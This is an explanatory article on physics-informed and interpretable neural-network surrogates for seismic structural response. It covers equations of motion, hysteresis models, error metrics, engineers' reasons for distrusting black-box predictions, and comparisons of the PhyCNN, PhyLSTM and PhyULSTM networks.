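# Physics-informed and interpretable deep learning for structural and earthquake engineering

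## How engineers predict earthquake response, and what deep learning replaces

Structural engineers predict how a building, bridge or dam will move in an earthquake by simulating it on a computer, but detailed simulations are slow. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits large neural networks to examples. A network trained on earlier simulations, or on sensor recordings from real buildings, can predict the motion in a fraction of the time. But an ordinary network has no built-in knowledge of mechanics, and it is hard to trace how it gets from the ground shaking to the predicted damage. Physics-informed deep learning adds mechanical knowledge to the network's inputs, training or design. Interpretable deep learning is meant to produce predictions that an engineer can inspect and question.

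### One mass on a spring

A heavy block of mass m sits on top of a light, flexible column whose foot is fixed to the ground. When the ground accelerates sideways, the block lags behind and the column bends. The block has displacement x, velocity v and acceleration a relative to the ground, and the ground has acceleration a_g, so the block's total acceleration is a + a_g. The only sideways force on the block comes from the bent column, which pushes back with a force h. Newton's second law then gives m·(a + a_g) = −h, or m·a + h = −m·a_g.

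A building with many floors follows the same equation, with lists and tables of numbers in place of single numbers:

M·a + h = −M·Γ·a_g

Here M is the mass matrix, which in a simple model has the mass of each floor along its diagonal. The vector a is the acceleration of each floor relative to the ground. Γ distributes the ground shaking over the floors, and is a column of ones if every floor sways in the direction of the shaking. The vector h is the restoring force, the internal force with which the structure resists displacement and motion. *A Physics-Informed U-Net-LSTM Network for Nonlinear Structural Response Under Seismic Excitation* (Biswas and Yadav, 2026) uses this form. Other papers, such as *A composition of simplified physics-based model with neural operator* (Kim, Yi and Wang, 2025), write the damping force as a separate term, but the physics is the same.

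Nearly all the difficulty is in h. In mild shaking, h is the sum of a spring force proportional to displacement and a damping force proportional to velocity, h = k·x + c·v, and the block returns to where it started. In strong shaking, steel stretches permanently and concrete cracks and crushes. Past this point, which engineers call yielding, the force rises little as displacement grows, and the structure may be left leaning. *Nonlinear Structural Analysis For Seismic Design* (Deierlein, Reinhorn and Willford, 2010), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that most buildings will deform well beyond the elastic range in a large earthquake, even though engineers usually design them with elastic analysis.

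After yielding, the same displacement can go with quite different forces, depending on how the structure got there. This dependence on past motion is hysteresis. A plot of force against displacement traces loops, and the area inside a loop is the energy that the structure absorbed in that cycle. A common mathematical description is the Bouc–Wen model, one of the systems on which Biswas and Yadav test their network. It adds an internal variable r:

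h = c·v + λ·k·x + (1 − λ)·k·r

dr/dt = v − α·|v|·|r|ⁿ⁻¹·r − β·v·|r|ⁿ

While r is small, the last two terms of the second equation have little effect, so r grows in step with x and the spring has its full stiffness k. As r grows, those terms offset v, r levels off, and only the fraction λ of the stiffness remains (one half in Biswas and Yadav's test). When the motion reverses, r starts to change again and the lost stiffness returns. The constants α, β and n set the shape of the loop and the sharpness of yielding. The present displacement and velocity are not enough to compute h, because r depends on all the earlier motion. Any network that replaces this calculation must also account for that history.

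Real members also deteriorate, which this simple version of Bouc–Wen leaves out. Deierlein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strength loss. In the first, a member loses strength from one loading cycle to the next but recovers much of it when pushed further. In the second, it loses strength within a single push, typically because concrete crushes or steel buckles. The second kind does more damage and can make a building lean further with each cycle until it collapses.

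For a whole building, engineers look most often at storey drift, the sideways displacement of one floor relative to the floor below, usually divided by the storey height. In a storey about 4 metres high, a drift of 1% is 4 centimetres. Drift is a good guide to damage in the frame, façades, partitions and flexible pipes. Damage to braced ceilings and equipment bolted to a floor depends more on floor acceleration, so engineers usually want both measures.

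### Simulating a whole building

A finite-element model divides a structure into small pieces joined at nodes, gives each piece a rule relating force to deformation, and assembles M and h from the pieces. Engineers choose how small to make the pieces. In the guide by Deierlein and colleagues, the models that need the least computation concentrate all yielding in a hinge or spring at each end of a beam or column. Fibre models divide the cross-section into strands of steel and concrete. The models that need the most computation divide the whole member into tiny elements. Finer models are not always better, because a simple spring calibrated on laboratory tests may reproduce the buckling of reinforcing bars that a fibre model misses.

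Nonlinear time-history analysis then runs such a model through a ground-motion record in small steps. At each step the program estimates the new displacements, computes the force in every member from its hysteresis rule, checks whether the forces balance, and corrects the estimate until they do. Ishikawa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning-Based Surrogate Modeling for Nonlinear Time-History Response Analysis*, use 40.96 seconds of shaking at 100 samples per second, which makes 4,096 steps. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the structure's state at the end of the previous one, and in a detailed model each correction means solving for a very large number of unknowns. Meng, Zhou and colleagues, in *A Physics-Informed Foundation Model for Real-Time High-Fidelity Structural Dynamics*, report that one detailed analysis typically takes hours to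 days. Vadyala, Betgeri and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Physics-based Machine Learning in Civil Engineering*, wrote that as a result engineers often kept their most detailed simulations for the final check of a design and did most of the design work with simpler models.

A simulation is a model, so a surrogate that reproduces it perfectly also reproduces its errors. Deierlein and colleagues warn that simulation results can be sensitive to modelling assumptions. They put the standard deviation of a computed response at roughly 50 to 80% of its mean, counting uncertainty in both the model and the shaking.

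### Why one simulation is never enough

Two earthquakes of the same nominal strength can differ in duration and frequency content, so a building may be barely affected by one and yield badly in the other. Engineers therefore simulate its response to many earthquake records. The American loading standard current in 2010 specified at least seven for design. That is enough to estimate the average response, but Deierlein and colleagues caution that it is too few to measure the spread reliably.

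Risk studies need far more simulations. One widely used procedure is incremental dynamic analysis, for which Vamvatsikos and Cornell (2002), in *Incremental Dynamic Analysis*, set out common terms and algorithms. The analyst scales a ground-motion record to a series of intensities, runs a time-history analysis at each, and plots the response (peak storey drift, say) against the intensity. The scaling normally continues until the model becomes unstable, and the analyst then repeats the process for a suite of records. Lin and Baker (2013) note that the procedure is nicknamed a "dynamic pushover", after the older static method of pushing a model sideways with a steadily growing load. Using forty records at twelve intensities requires 480 simulations of one building.

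Large, distant earthquakes and small, close ones produce different kinds of shaking, and which kind contributes most to the hazard at a site depends on the intensity. Kohrangi, Vamvatsikos and Bazzurro (2020), in *Multi-level conditional spectrum-based record selection for IDA*, note that the method's single set of records therefore introduces a bias that grows with the scaling. Multiple-stripe analysis instead uses a different set of records at each intensity.

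Engineers turn drifts into consequences by sorting damage into a few damage states. Hazus, the loss-estimation method documented in the *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024) from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, uses the states slight, moderate, extensive and complete. The US Geological Survey's page *Selecting Model Building Type and Code Era* describes the mildest category for a small wood-frame house as no damage or small plaster cracks at the corners of doors and windows. In a concrete frame, slight damage means hairline cracks near some joints, and extensive damage means some members have reached their ultimate capacity.

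A fragility curve gives the probability that a structure reaches a given damage state, as a function of shaking intensity. Incremental dynamic analysis yields one quite directly: choose the drift that marks the damage state, note the intensity at which each record first pushes the building past it, and plot the fraction of records that have done so by each intensity. Engineers usually smooth the result with a lognormal curve,

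P(damage state reached | intensity s) = Φ( ln(s/θ) / β ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the intensity at which the probability is one half, and β measures the spread. With θ = 0.6 g and β = 0.5, shaking of 0.3 g gives a probability of about 8%, and shaking of 1.2 g about 92%. (Some methods also draw fragility curves for single components, such as a partition wall, with drift in place of shaking intensity on the horizontal axis.)

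These curves are one step in a longer calculation called performance-based earthquake engineering. It starts with the likelihood of strong shaking at a site, then estimates the response of the structure, the damage to its components, and the resulting deaths, repair costs and downtime. Ishikawa and colleagues simulated 50 years of earthquakes at a site 10,000 times and obtained 250,476 ground motions. At one hour per analysis, the low end of the range for detailed models, a single computer would need more than 28 years to analyze them all.

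### What a surrogate takes in and puts out

A surrogate model is a fast learned model used in place of the slow simulation. In the chain from hazard to loss, it replaces the response calculation and sometimes the damage step. Ahmad and Husain (2025), in *Applications of Machine Learning in Seismic Performance Assessment*, reviewed 150 papers and sorted the models by what they predict. Some take the dimensions and materials of a wall or column and return its strength or how it fails. Others take a description of the building and a few numbers about the shaking, and return a peak drift or a damage state. The most ambitious take the full ground-motion record and return the full history of the response, as time-history analysis does. Most of the research on physics-informed networks is about this last group.

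Ishikawa and colleagues, for example, built a surrogate for a 20-storey steel frame. It takes in 4,096 values of ground acceleration and outputs 4,096 values of drift for each of the 20 storeys. A second network does the same for floor accelerations. The researchers needed only 20 simulations of the frame to train both networks, because they first trained a network on 1,200 simulations of a single mass on a yielding spring, which require far less computation, and then added new layers for the frame. The surrogate could process all 250,476 ground motions.

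The network is trained for one building, however, so a different frame needs a new network. Meng and colleagues instead input the building's mass and stiffness along with the shaking, so that a single model can serve many buildings. They report that their model runs about 4,400 times faster than finite-element analysis for frames and 40,500 times faster for shear-wall buildings. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because the simulations ran on a conventional processor and the network on a graphics processor. The ratios also leave out the time spent generating the training data, which took more than two million simulations. A surrogate saves computation only if engineers use it for many more predictions than the number of simulations needed to train it.

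All these surrogates are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known examples. The networks differ in how they connect one moment in time, or one part of a building, with another.

- A convolutional network slides short filters along the record, so that each output depends on a window of neighbouring values. Stacking layers widens the window.
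- A long short-term memory (LSTM) network works through the record step by step and carries an internal state along. Adjustable gates set how much of that state to keep, overwrite and pass on, which suits a structure whose restoring force depends on its past.
- A transformer computes, for each time step, how much weight to give every other step available to it, and so links distant moments directly.
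- A graph network treats floors or joints as points and the members between them as links, and updates each point from its neighbours. The same weights can then serve buildings of different layout.
- A neural operator learns a mapping from one whole function to another, here from ground motion to response, and is less tied to a particular sampling rate. Kim and colleagues use the Fourier version, which adjusts the frequency components of a signal; another version, DeepONet, handles the input function and the point of interest in separate networks.

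Researchers often combine these architectures. Biswas and Yadav pass the output of a convolutional network to an LSTM, and Meng and colleagues place a transformer after a graph network.

### How to score a prediction

Let y be the true response and ŷ the predicted one. The most common score is the correlation coefficient,

r = Cov(y, ŷ) / √( Var(y)·Var(ŷ) ),

which is 1 when the two histories rise and fall together in fixed proportion. It measures shape and timing and ignores size: a prediction exactly half as large as the truth has a correlation of 1.

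Normalised error does take account of size. At each time step it is

e = (y − ŷ) / max|y|,

the miss as a fraction of the largest true response in the record. Meng and colleagues average its absolute value over time, separately for each floor, so that upper floors with large movements do not swamp the lower ones. Biswas and Yadav also count the share of time steps at which e lies within ±5%. They call this share a "confidence interval", which it is not. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity, whereas this is a tally of past misses. A related score, the relative L2 error, divides the overall size of the miss by the overall size of the true response, so quiet stretches cannot dilute it in the same way.

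Peak error is the error in the largest response of a record, as a percentage of the true peak. It doesn't measure timing, but it usually matters more for safety than the other error measures, because damage states and fragility curves depend mostly on the largest drift.

The scores can differ greatly for the same model. In a 50-second record sampled 20 times a second, about 1,000 time steps, a building might move strongly for 3 seconds and stay below 5% of its peak response for the other 47. A "model" that predicts zero at every step, whatever the earthquake, would be within the band for those 47 seconds and score about 94%, but its peak error would be 100%. The table adds a second bad model, which gets the shape and timing of the response exactly right but the size wrong by half. The average error is calculated by assuming that the response during the 3 strong seconds averages half its peak.

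| Score | Always predicts zero | Right shape, half the size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | undefined | 1.00 |
| Average normalised error | about 3% | about 1.5% |
| Time steps within ±5% of the peak | about 94% | about 94% |
| Relative L2 error | 100% | 50% |
| Peak error | 100% | 50% |

Here a trivial model has an average error of only 3%, so readers cannot judge such a figure without knowing how much of the record is quiet. Published results show a milder gap between accuracy over the whole record and accuracy at the peak. For a real six-storey hotel, Biswas and Yadav report at least 98% of time steps within the band but a mean peak error of about 12%.

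### Obeying physics, being explainable, being reliable

Biswas and Yadav conclude that their network is "reliable, interpretable, and physically grounded". A model can have any of these three properties without the others, though papers in this field often treat them as one.

A model is physically consistent if its predictions satisfy some stated law. The value of this depends on the law and on how strictly the predictions satisfy it. Ishikawa and colleagues, for instance, penalise their first network during training when its predicted displacement does not match the integral of its predicted velocity. They call this "a weak physical regularization rather than a rigorous physical constraint", and the penalty involves no forces. A model is explainable if a person can find out why it gave a particular answer, either by reading the model itself or by using a separate method. A model is reliable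 if its errors stay acceptably small on the structures and earthquakes it will be used for, and only tests on such cases can establish this.

The model that always predicts zero can satisfy the equation of motion and is easy to understand completely, yet it is useless for any building that bends. If the floors never move relative to the ground, a is zero, and the equation holds exactly as long as h equals −M·Γ·a_g. This is the correct solution for a perfectly rigid building. But it violates the relation between force and deformation in real columns and beams, which is the part of the physics engineers know least well. Conversely, a network that nobody can interpret may still predict drifts accurately and consistently for buildings like those it learned from.

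Biswas and Yadav support their three adjectives with correlations, error scores, hysteresis loops and frequency spectra, all of which compare a predicted response with a reference response. These comparisons are evidence of accuracy on the cases tested, and the loops also give some evidence that the forces behave sensibly, but none of them explains why the model predicted a particular drift.

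## Why engineers distrust black-box predictions

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are too complicated for a person to follow. In *Making the Black Box Transparent*, Zaker Esteghamati, Wang and colleagues name this opacity among the main barriers to wider use of machine learning in structural engineering. This is the judgement of twelve university researchers, not a survey of practising engineers. Engineers have several reasons for distrust, and some would apply equally to a model that anyone could understand.

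### Following the force through the building

When the ground shakes, the force from each floor has to travel through beams, columns and walls to the foundation. Engineers call this route the load path, and much of seismic design is deciding where along it the structure will yield. A well-detailed beam that yields in bending can absorb energy for many cycles, while a column that fails in shear, along a diagonal crack, may lose most of its strength at once.

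With a finite-element model, an engineer can look up the force in a suspect column and compare it with the column's capacity. A surrogate that returns only drifts does not allow this check, and drift alone can mislead. A column held against rotation at both ends resists sideways movement with a stiffness of 12·E·I/L³, where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the cross-section and L is the free height. If a half-height masonry wall braces the lower part of one column, L halves and the column becomes eight times as stiff. For the same movement of the floor above, it carries eight times the force of its neighbours until it cracks. Such "short columns" are a familiar cause of earthquake damage, so a storey that contains them can be in much more danger than one that does not, even if both have the same drift.

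Part of this objection concerns what the surrogate puts out, and an engineer can partly meet it without opening the network. Newton's second law gives the horizontal force V passing through a storey, if the masses and total accelerations of the floors it supports are known:

V = −Σ mᵢ·(aᵢ + a_g)

Some surrogates, such as the second network of Ishikawa and colleagues, predict floor accelerations, which an engineer can check against the strength of the columns. If a storey supports five floors of 500 tonnes each, and their total acceleration averages 0.3 g at some instant, the storey carries about 7.4 meganewtons of horizontal force. If its columns can carry only 5 meganewtons, the prediction is impossible. But this check does not show how the columns share the force or which of them would fail first.

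Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues distinguish several senses of transparency. In one, a model is transparent if a person could carry out its calculation unaided. Neither a finite-element model of a tower nor a neural network meets this standard. In another, a model is transparent if a person can take it apart and explain each piece. The finite-element model does much better by this standard because each element represents part of a real beam or wall. The individual weights of an ordinary neural network usually correspond to nothing in the building, so engineers cannot trace a suspicious prediction to an incorrectly modeled beam or wall.

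### Few damaging earthquakes to learn from

Design codes often use a level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at a site in 50 years. Sensors in a building have only about a 4% chance of recording shaking that strong in 20 years (1 − 0.9^0.4). Recordings from real buildings are therefore mostly of mild motion, in which the structure stayed elastic.

Recordings of mild shaking contain almost no information about when a structure will yield. Suppose two blocks stand on columns of equal stiffness, but one column yields at a displacement of 2 centimetres and the other at 5. The blocks behave identically in every earthquake that moves them less than 2 centimetres, so no learning method can use those recordings to distinguish them. At 10 centimetres, the second column resists with two and a half times the force of the first, assuming that the force stays constant after yielding.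 An engineer who calibrates a finite-element model to the same recordings lacks the same information, but can get it from the drawings, which give the amount of steel, and from laboratory tests, which show when such columns yield. A network can use that knowledge only if someone puts it into the inputs, the training or the design.

Simulation gets around the shortage of data, because researchers can scale up the shaking until the simulated building collapses. Engineers then mostly question the simulation program rather than the network. The training data can also still have gaps, such as very long earthquakes or the final cycles of shaking before collapse.

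A network can also learn patterns that hold in its training data by accident, which researchers call shortcut learning. Shen (2022) notes in the general essay *Trust in AI* that deep networks do this routinely. If most of the damaging records in a training set come from large, distant earthquakes, long shaking and heavy damage tend to occur together. The network might treat duration as a sign of damage and then underestimate the effect of a short, violent pulse from a nearby fault. Test records from the same collection would not expose the mistake, because they contain the same coincidence.

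An engineer could expose a network's reliance on duration by feeding it artificial records that differ only in duration, or by testing it on earthquakes of another kind. But the engineer would first have to suspect duration. This is a good argument for being able to look inside the network, or at least for methods such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the prediction and may suggest what to test.

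### Errors that averages hide

Aziz (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in structural engineering from 2020 to 2024 and reported accuracy scores above 0.80 for the commonly used algorithms. A model can score well on accuracy, or on the share of time steps within ±5%, and still miss the cases engineers care about most.

The effect of peak-drift errors on estimated risk depends heavily on whether they lean one way. The earlier fragility curve, with θ = 0.6 g and β = 0.5, gives an 8% chance of damage at 0.3 g. If a surrogate underestimates every peak by 12%, and drift grows in proportion to intensity, the building will seem to need stronger shaking to reach the damage state. θ rises to about 0.68 g, and the calculated chance at 0.3 g falls to 5%, a drop of more than a third. If errors of similar size fall evenly on both sides, they widen the curve only a little, and the chance is about 9%. Biswas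 and Yadav report a mean peak error of 12% for a six-storey hotel, which could fit either case because the average size of the errors doesn't show their direction.

This objection seems to me the soundest on the list, and it has nothing to do with opacity.

A fully readable formula can also be biased at the peak. Researchers could largely answer the objection by publishing signed peak errors for the strongest records in their tests.

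### The engineer who signs

Under the code of ethics of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), members may sign or seal only work that they prepared or reviewed, or that others did under their charge. In a 2024 policy statement, the society added that AI cannot bear responsibility for engineering work or replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. An engineer who relies on a surrogate model's drift prediction is therefore responsible for it, even if someone else trained the model.

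Engineers have reason to want predictions they can review. ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' loading standard, requires independent review of the ground motions, modelling assumptions and results when a design is based on nonlinear time-history analysis. Reviewers of a surrogate model would also have to judge its training data and tests, with little help from design codes. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Advancing Civil Engineering* (Bahadori-Jahromi, Room and colleagues, 2025), a review of a decade of research, lists the absence of AI provisions in design codes among the obstacles to adoption. It also describes explanation tools such as SHAP as being of limited practical use so far where safety is at stake.

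The codes do not mention neural network surrogates, but they do not forbid them. ASCE 7 has a performance-based route that lets designers depart from the usual methods if they demonstrate adequate performance through analysis or testing. A design team could try to justify a surrogate that way, though it might have to run many of the simulations the surrogate was meant to replace. The problem is much smaller if engineers use the surrogate to sort through hundreds of early design options and then simulate the chosen one in full. Bahadori-Jahromi and colleagues likewise see AI as a complement to traditional methods.

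Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues suggest that legal requirements such as a "right to explanation" may soon make explainable models necessary in engineering. European law gives this only modest support. The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, and a 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices, but the law on construction products is not one of them. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The listed uses include safety components in operating road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not building design.

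Software that predicts the drift of a planned office block therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk category, though a system that monitors a road bridge and closes it after an earthquake might qualify. The Act's right to an explanation covers decisions that significantly affect a particular person, and a drift prediction alone is not such a decision. For most structural analysis, the pressure to explain predictions comes from professional duty and design review.

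### What engineers already take on trust

Engineers have long used formulas that nobody derived from mechanics. ASCE 7 estimates the natural period of a concrete frame, which is the time it takes to sway back and forth once, as

T = 0.0466·H^0.9,

where H is the height in metres and T is in seconds. A 30-metre frame gets a period of about 1 second. Researchers obtained the constants by fitting a curve to periods measured in real buildings during earthquakes. The standard even allows this curve to overrule a mechanical model. A longer period usually means a smaller design force, so if a computer model gives a much longer period than the formula, the engineer must cap it at 1.4 to 1.7 times the formula's value when calculating the minimum strength.

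So engineers accept purely empirical predictions, and sometimes prefer them. But this formula has one input and two constants, so anyone can plot it against the measurements to see how well it fits and what range the data cover. Nobody can do that for a network that takes in thousands of acceleration values.

Commercial analysis software resembles a neural network in that few of its users have read the code. But the software solves published equations, so a second program given the same model should produce nearly the same answer. Two networks trained on the same examples may disagree about an unfamiliar earthquake, and engineers have no equation for checking which is right.

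Mechanical models can also give inaccurate predictions, as blind-prediction contests show. The organisers announce a laboratory test, give entrants the details of the specimen and the shaking, and collect predictions before releasing the measurements. In 2010 the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center ran such a contest on a full-size concrete bridge column with a block of more than 200 tonnes on top, which is nearly the simplest structure an earthquake engineer could be asked to analyse. Forty-one teams entered, and each could trace its prediction through a mechanical model. Many of the predictions were still far off, and those for peak displacement had a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the mean, averaged over the earthquakes in the test.

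The contest shows that a traceable prediction can be inaccurate. It does not show that a network would have done better, and a network trained on one team's simulations would have reproduced that team's mistakes. The teams could also learn from the result by changing the damping or the model of the reinforcing steel, running the analysis again and seeing which assumption had caused the error.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

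Shen argues against requiring interpretability in general. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, and gradually stop as they learn to trust it. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run a model at will on any input is both necessary and sufficient.

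In this account, trust always concerns a "contract", which specifies the tasks the model should perform, the kind of data it will meet and what counts as success. The trustworthiness of the model is then a conditional probability:

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Users can gather evidence about a model by looking inside it or by testing it. If they can draw plenty of samples from the conditions in the contract, they can measure how often the model succeeds.

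Engineers can test a neural-network surrogate of a simulation without knowing anything about the network's weights. Suppose the surrogate must match the peak drift of a finite-element model within 10% for a defined population of earthquakes. An engineer draws 50 new records from that population, runs both models and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 6%, the probability of seeing no failures would be only 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the engineer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The test does not settle whether a failure rate of a few per cent is acceptable, and showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

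Building owners care about a different contract, that the model will correctly predict what their building does in the next large earthquake, and nobody can draw samples from that event to test it. Shen acknowledges that users must then infer the model's behaviour from indirect evidence, and that interpretability can help by reducing the data they need and by making vaguely specified contracts easier to handle. So even on Shen's terms, knowing how a model works should be more useful in earthquake engineering than it usually is. However, an explanation may be wrong, and a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

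### Rating a building from a photograph

A paid online service in Turkey already offers AI earthquake assessment to the public. A June 2026 report by the state broadcaster TRT Haber, *Fotoğraf üzerinden bina sağlamlığını analiz eden uygulama geliştirildi*, described it as an application that analyses a building's strengths and weaknesses from photographs. Şenol Hakan Kutoğlu, a professor of geomatics (surveying and mapping) at Zonguldak Bülent Ecevit University, developed it. The service promises a preliminary report in 10 to 15 minutes. It does not simulate the building's motion, so it is much cruder than the surrogates that replace time-history analysis.

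*Prof. Dr. Kutoğlu*, a report by the news agency DHA dated 10 October 2026, explains how the program works. The user enters an address, and the program looks up the soil conditions and seismic hazard level there. The AI checks a clear photograph of the façade for geometric weaknesses such as short columns, overhangs and a soft storey (one much more flexible than those above it). The program then scores the building in a format based on FEMA's rapid visual screening, in which weaknesses lower the score.

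After a seven-storey building collapsed in the Maltepe district of Istanbul, Kutoğlu ran the program on a photograph taken nine months earlier. DHA reports that the program found a sloping site, wide spans, a soft storey, short columns and heavy mass on the upper floor. It scored the building 0.5 out of 3 and rated it "very high risk" with a stated probability of 95%. It is unclear what that percentage measures. In FEMA's handbook, a score S corresponds to a collapse probability of 10⁻ˢ in very strong shaking, so 0.5 would mean about one in three. If the Turkish service keeps FEMA's scale, the 95% cannot be the chance of collapse, and may only be the program's confidence in the category.

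This appears to be the only public test of the service. The developer ran it on one building, knowing that the building had collapsed. A program that rated every building in Istanbul as very high risk would also have passed.

The service gives its reasons in terms any structural engineer would recognise, and an owner can check from outside whether the ground floor is as open as the report says. But a façade photograph cannot show the strength of the concrete or the amount of steel inside it. In *Riskli Yapıların Tespitinde Sokak Tarama Yöntemi Sınır Değerlerinin İrdelenmesi*, a study of the thresholds and limits of Turkey's street-survey method, Akansel lists inadequate material quality among the problems of the country's largely old building stock. Street surveys are meant to set priorities across many buildings, where mistakes about individual ones matter less.

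Kutoğlu told DHA that the result is not a final assessment, and that citizens can use it to decide whether to seek a fuller engineering inspection. The most dangerous error is therefore a falsely reassuring score, because the owner of a weak building may skip the inspection. The Maltepe case cannot show how often this happens. *Betonarme binaların Türkiye Bina Deprem Yönetmeliği 2018 ve riskli yapıların tespiti analizlerinin*, Güngör Yücekaya's 2025 doctoral thesis at the same university, compared rapid visual screening with full code-based analysis of concrete buildings, and the photo service needs a similar comparison. Researchers could also run the service on older photographs of several hundred buildings that went through the February 2023 earthquakes in southern Turkey, both collapsed and intact, and count how many of the collapsed buildings it rated as safe.

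## Putting the equations of motion into the training objective

A network trained only on examples can predict velocities that don't match the displacements it predicts, or forces that don't balance. The most common remedy is a physics loss, a penalty in the training objective for predictions that violate a stated equation. Researchers can add one without changing the network's architecture. The penalty applies only during training, so the trained network can still violate the equation for a new earthquake.

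### The loss, term by term

One influential line of work starts by dividing the equation of motion by the mass matrix, which gives

a + g + Γ·a_g = 0.

Here g = M⁻¹·h is the restoring force per unit of mass. It has units of acceleration but is not the acceleration due to gravity. For each ground-motion record, the network outputs histories of displacement x̂, velocity v̂ and force ĝ, where the hats mark predictions.

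The training program then works out how fast the predictions change, using finite differences. For step i of a record with time step Δt, the slope of the displacement is

D x̂ᵢ = (x̂ᵢ₊₁ − x̂ᵢ₋₁) / (2·Δt).

If the steps are 0.05 seconds apart and the predicted displacement goes from 0.09 metres to 0.11 metres over two steps, the slope in the middle is 0.2 metres per second. The same operation on v̂ gives the predicted acceleration. Training minimises the sum of two quantities, each averaged over the training records:

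L_data = |x̂ − x|² + |v̂ − v|² + |ĝ − g|²

L_physics = |v̂ − D x̂|² + |D v̂ + ĝ + Γ·a_g|²

The data loss compares the predictions with the simulated or measured response. The first part of the physics loss penalises differences between the predicted velocity and the time derivative of the predicted displacement. The second part penalises the residual of the equation of motion, which is the amount by which the predicted forces fail to balance.

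L_physics contains no mass, stiffness or strength terms because dividing by M removed the mass and ĝ represents the combined effect of the columns and beams. The penalty therefore has the same form for a timber house and a concrete tower.

### From PhyCNN to PhyULSTM

Zhang, Liu and Sun (2019), in *Physics-guided Convolutional Neural Network (PhyCNN) for Data-driven Seismic Response Modeling*, used this loss to train a network with five convolutional layers. Their simulated test structure was a single mass on a spring, with

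h = c·v + k₁·x + k₂·x³

and m = 1, c = 1, k₁ = 20 and k₂ = 200 in kilograms, newtons, metres and seconds. They simulated its response to 100 earthquake records, each 50 seconds long with 20 samples per second, and trained the network on only ten of them.

This oscillator is nonlinear but does not behave like a damaged building. The cubic term makes the spring stiffer as it stretches, whereas a yielding column gets softer. The force depends only on the present displacement and velocity, so the mass always returns to where it started. In *PI-LSTM*, Liu, Li and Wang (2023) objected that the example was more mathematical than structural and added a test with a mass of 100 tonnes and a period of half a second, which is closer to a one-storey concrete building.

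The PhyCNN team modeled yielding structures in a second paper, *Physics-Informed Multi-LSTM Networks for Metamodeling of Nonlinear Structures* (Zhang, Liu and Sun, 2020). Their PhyLSTM² uses one LSTM to predict displacement, velocity and the hysteretic variable r from the ground motion, and a second LSTM to compute ĝ from those three. The force is no longer a free output, because the second network has to apply the same learned force law to every record. PhyLSTM³ adds a third network for the rate of change of r. The researchers also applied the physics loss to extra ground motions for which they supplied no response data.

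PhyLSTM² and PhyLSTM³ were both tested on a simulated three-storey steel frame. The training and validation data were 46 simulations from seven earthquakes, and the test data were 760 simulations from 90 others. The worst correlation between predicted and true displacement was 0.74 for PhyLSTM² and 0.76 for PhyLSTM³, against 0.25 for an ordinary LSTM. In the plotted examples, the ordinary LSTM got the peaks and timing roughly right but misjudged the displacement left over after the shaking.

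PhyULSTM, by Biswas and Yadav, returns to a single network that outputs ĝ directly. The ground motion first passes through a U-Net, a convolutional network that picks up both slow and fast patterns by compressing the record to coarser time steps and then expanding it again. An LSTM then turns the U-Net's output into the response. Biswas and Yadav tested the network on Zhang and colleagues' oscillator, once with full training data (displacement, velocity and force) and once with accelerations alone.

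| | PhyULSTM, full data | PhyCNN, full data | PhyULSTM, acceleration only | PhyCNN, acceleration only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training / test records | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Mean peak error | 8.92% | 14.94% | 4.37% | 12.83% |
| Median peak error | 5.76% | 10.59% | 2.17% | 11.88% |
| Displacement histories correlated above 0.9 | 96.7% | 61.1% | 94% | 80% |
| Mean relative L2 error | 19.28% | 47.40% | 20.95% | 51.50% |

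PhyULSTM did better than PhyCNN on every measure. With full data, some of PhyCNN's peak errors exceeded 100%. PhyULSTM's mean peak error was 8.92% with full data and 4.37% with accelerations alone, but these two figures are not comparable because Biswas and Yadav used five times as many training records in the acceleration-only test.

Their third simulated test used a single mass with Bouc–Wen hysteresis, shaken by random noise. They trained on ten records with known responses and 50 ground motions without responses. Displacement correlations on the unseen records ranged from 0.911 to 1.000, against the ranges they quote of 0.77 to 0.99 for PhyLSTM³ and 0.19 to 0.85 for PhyLSTM². The lower figures are the worst cases that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the upper figures come from a single example record, so the older networks' best results were probably higher. PhyULSTM also learned from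 accelerations, while the PhyLSTM networks had only displacements and velocities. The simulated structure keeps half its stiffness after yielding, which makes this a relatively easy test.

### Did the physics term cause the improvement?

In the full-data test, PhyULSTM and PhyCNN use the same loss, which gives equal weight to the three data terms and two physics terms above. The rise from 61.1% to 96.7% must therefore come from the different network or the way Biswas and Yadav trained it, so it is not evidence that the physics terms help. In the acceleration-only test, PhyCNN's loss contains only the mismatch between predicted and measured acceleration, while PhyULSTM's also contains both physics terms. Because the loss and the network both differ, the effect of the physics terms is harder to isolate.

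Liu and colleagues also kept the loss fixed. They used the PhyCNN data but replaced the convolutional network with an LSTM, and accuracy rose considerably. Their network also takes the structure's previous response as input, which PhyCNN does not, so the LSTM may account for only part of the improvement.

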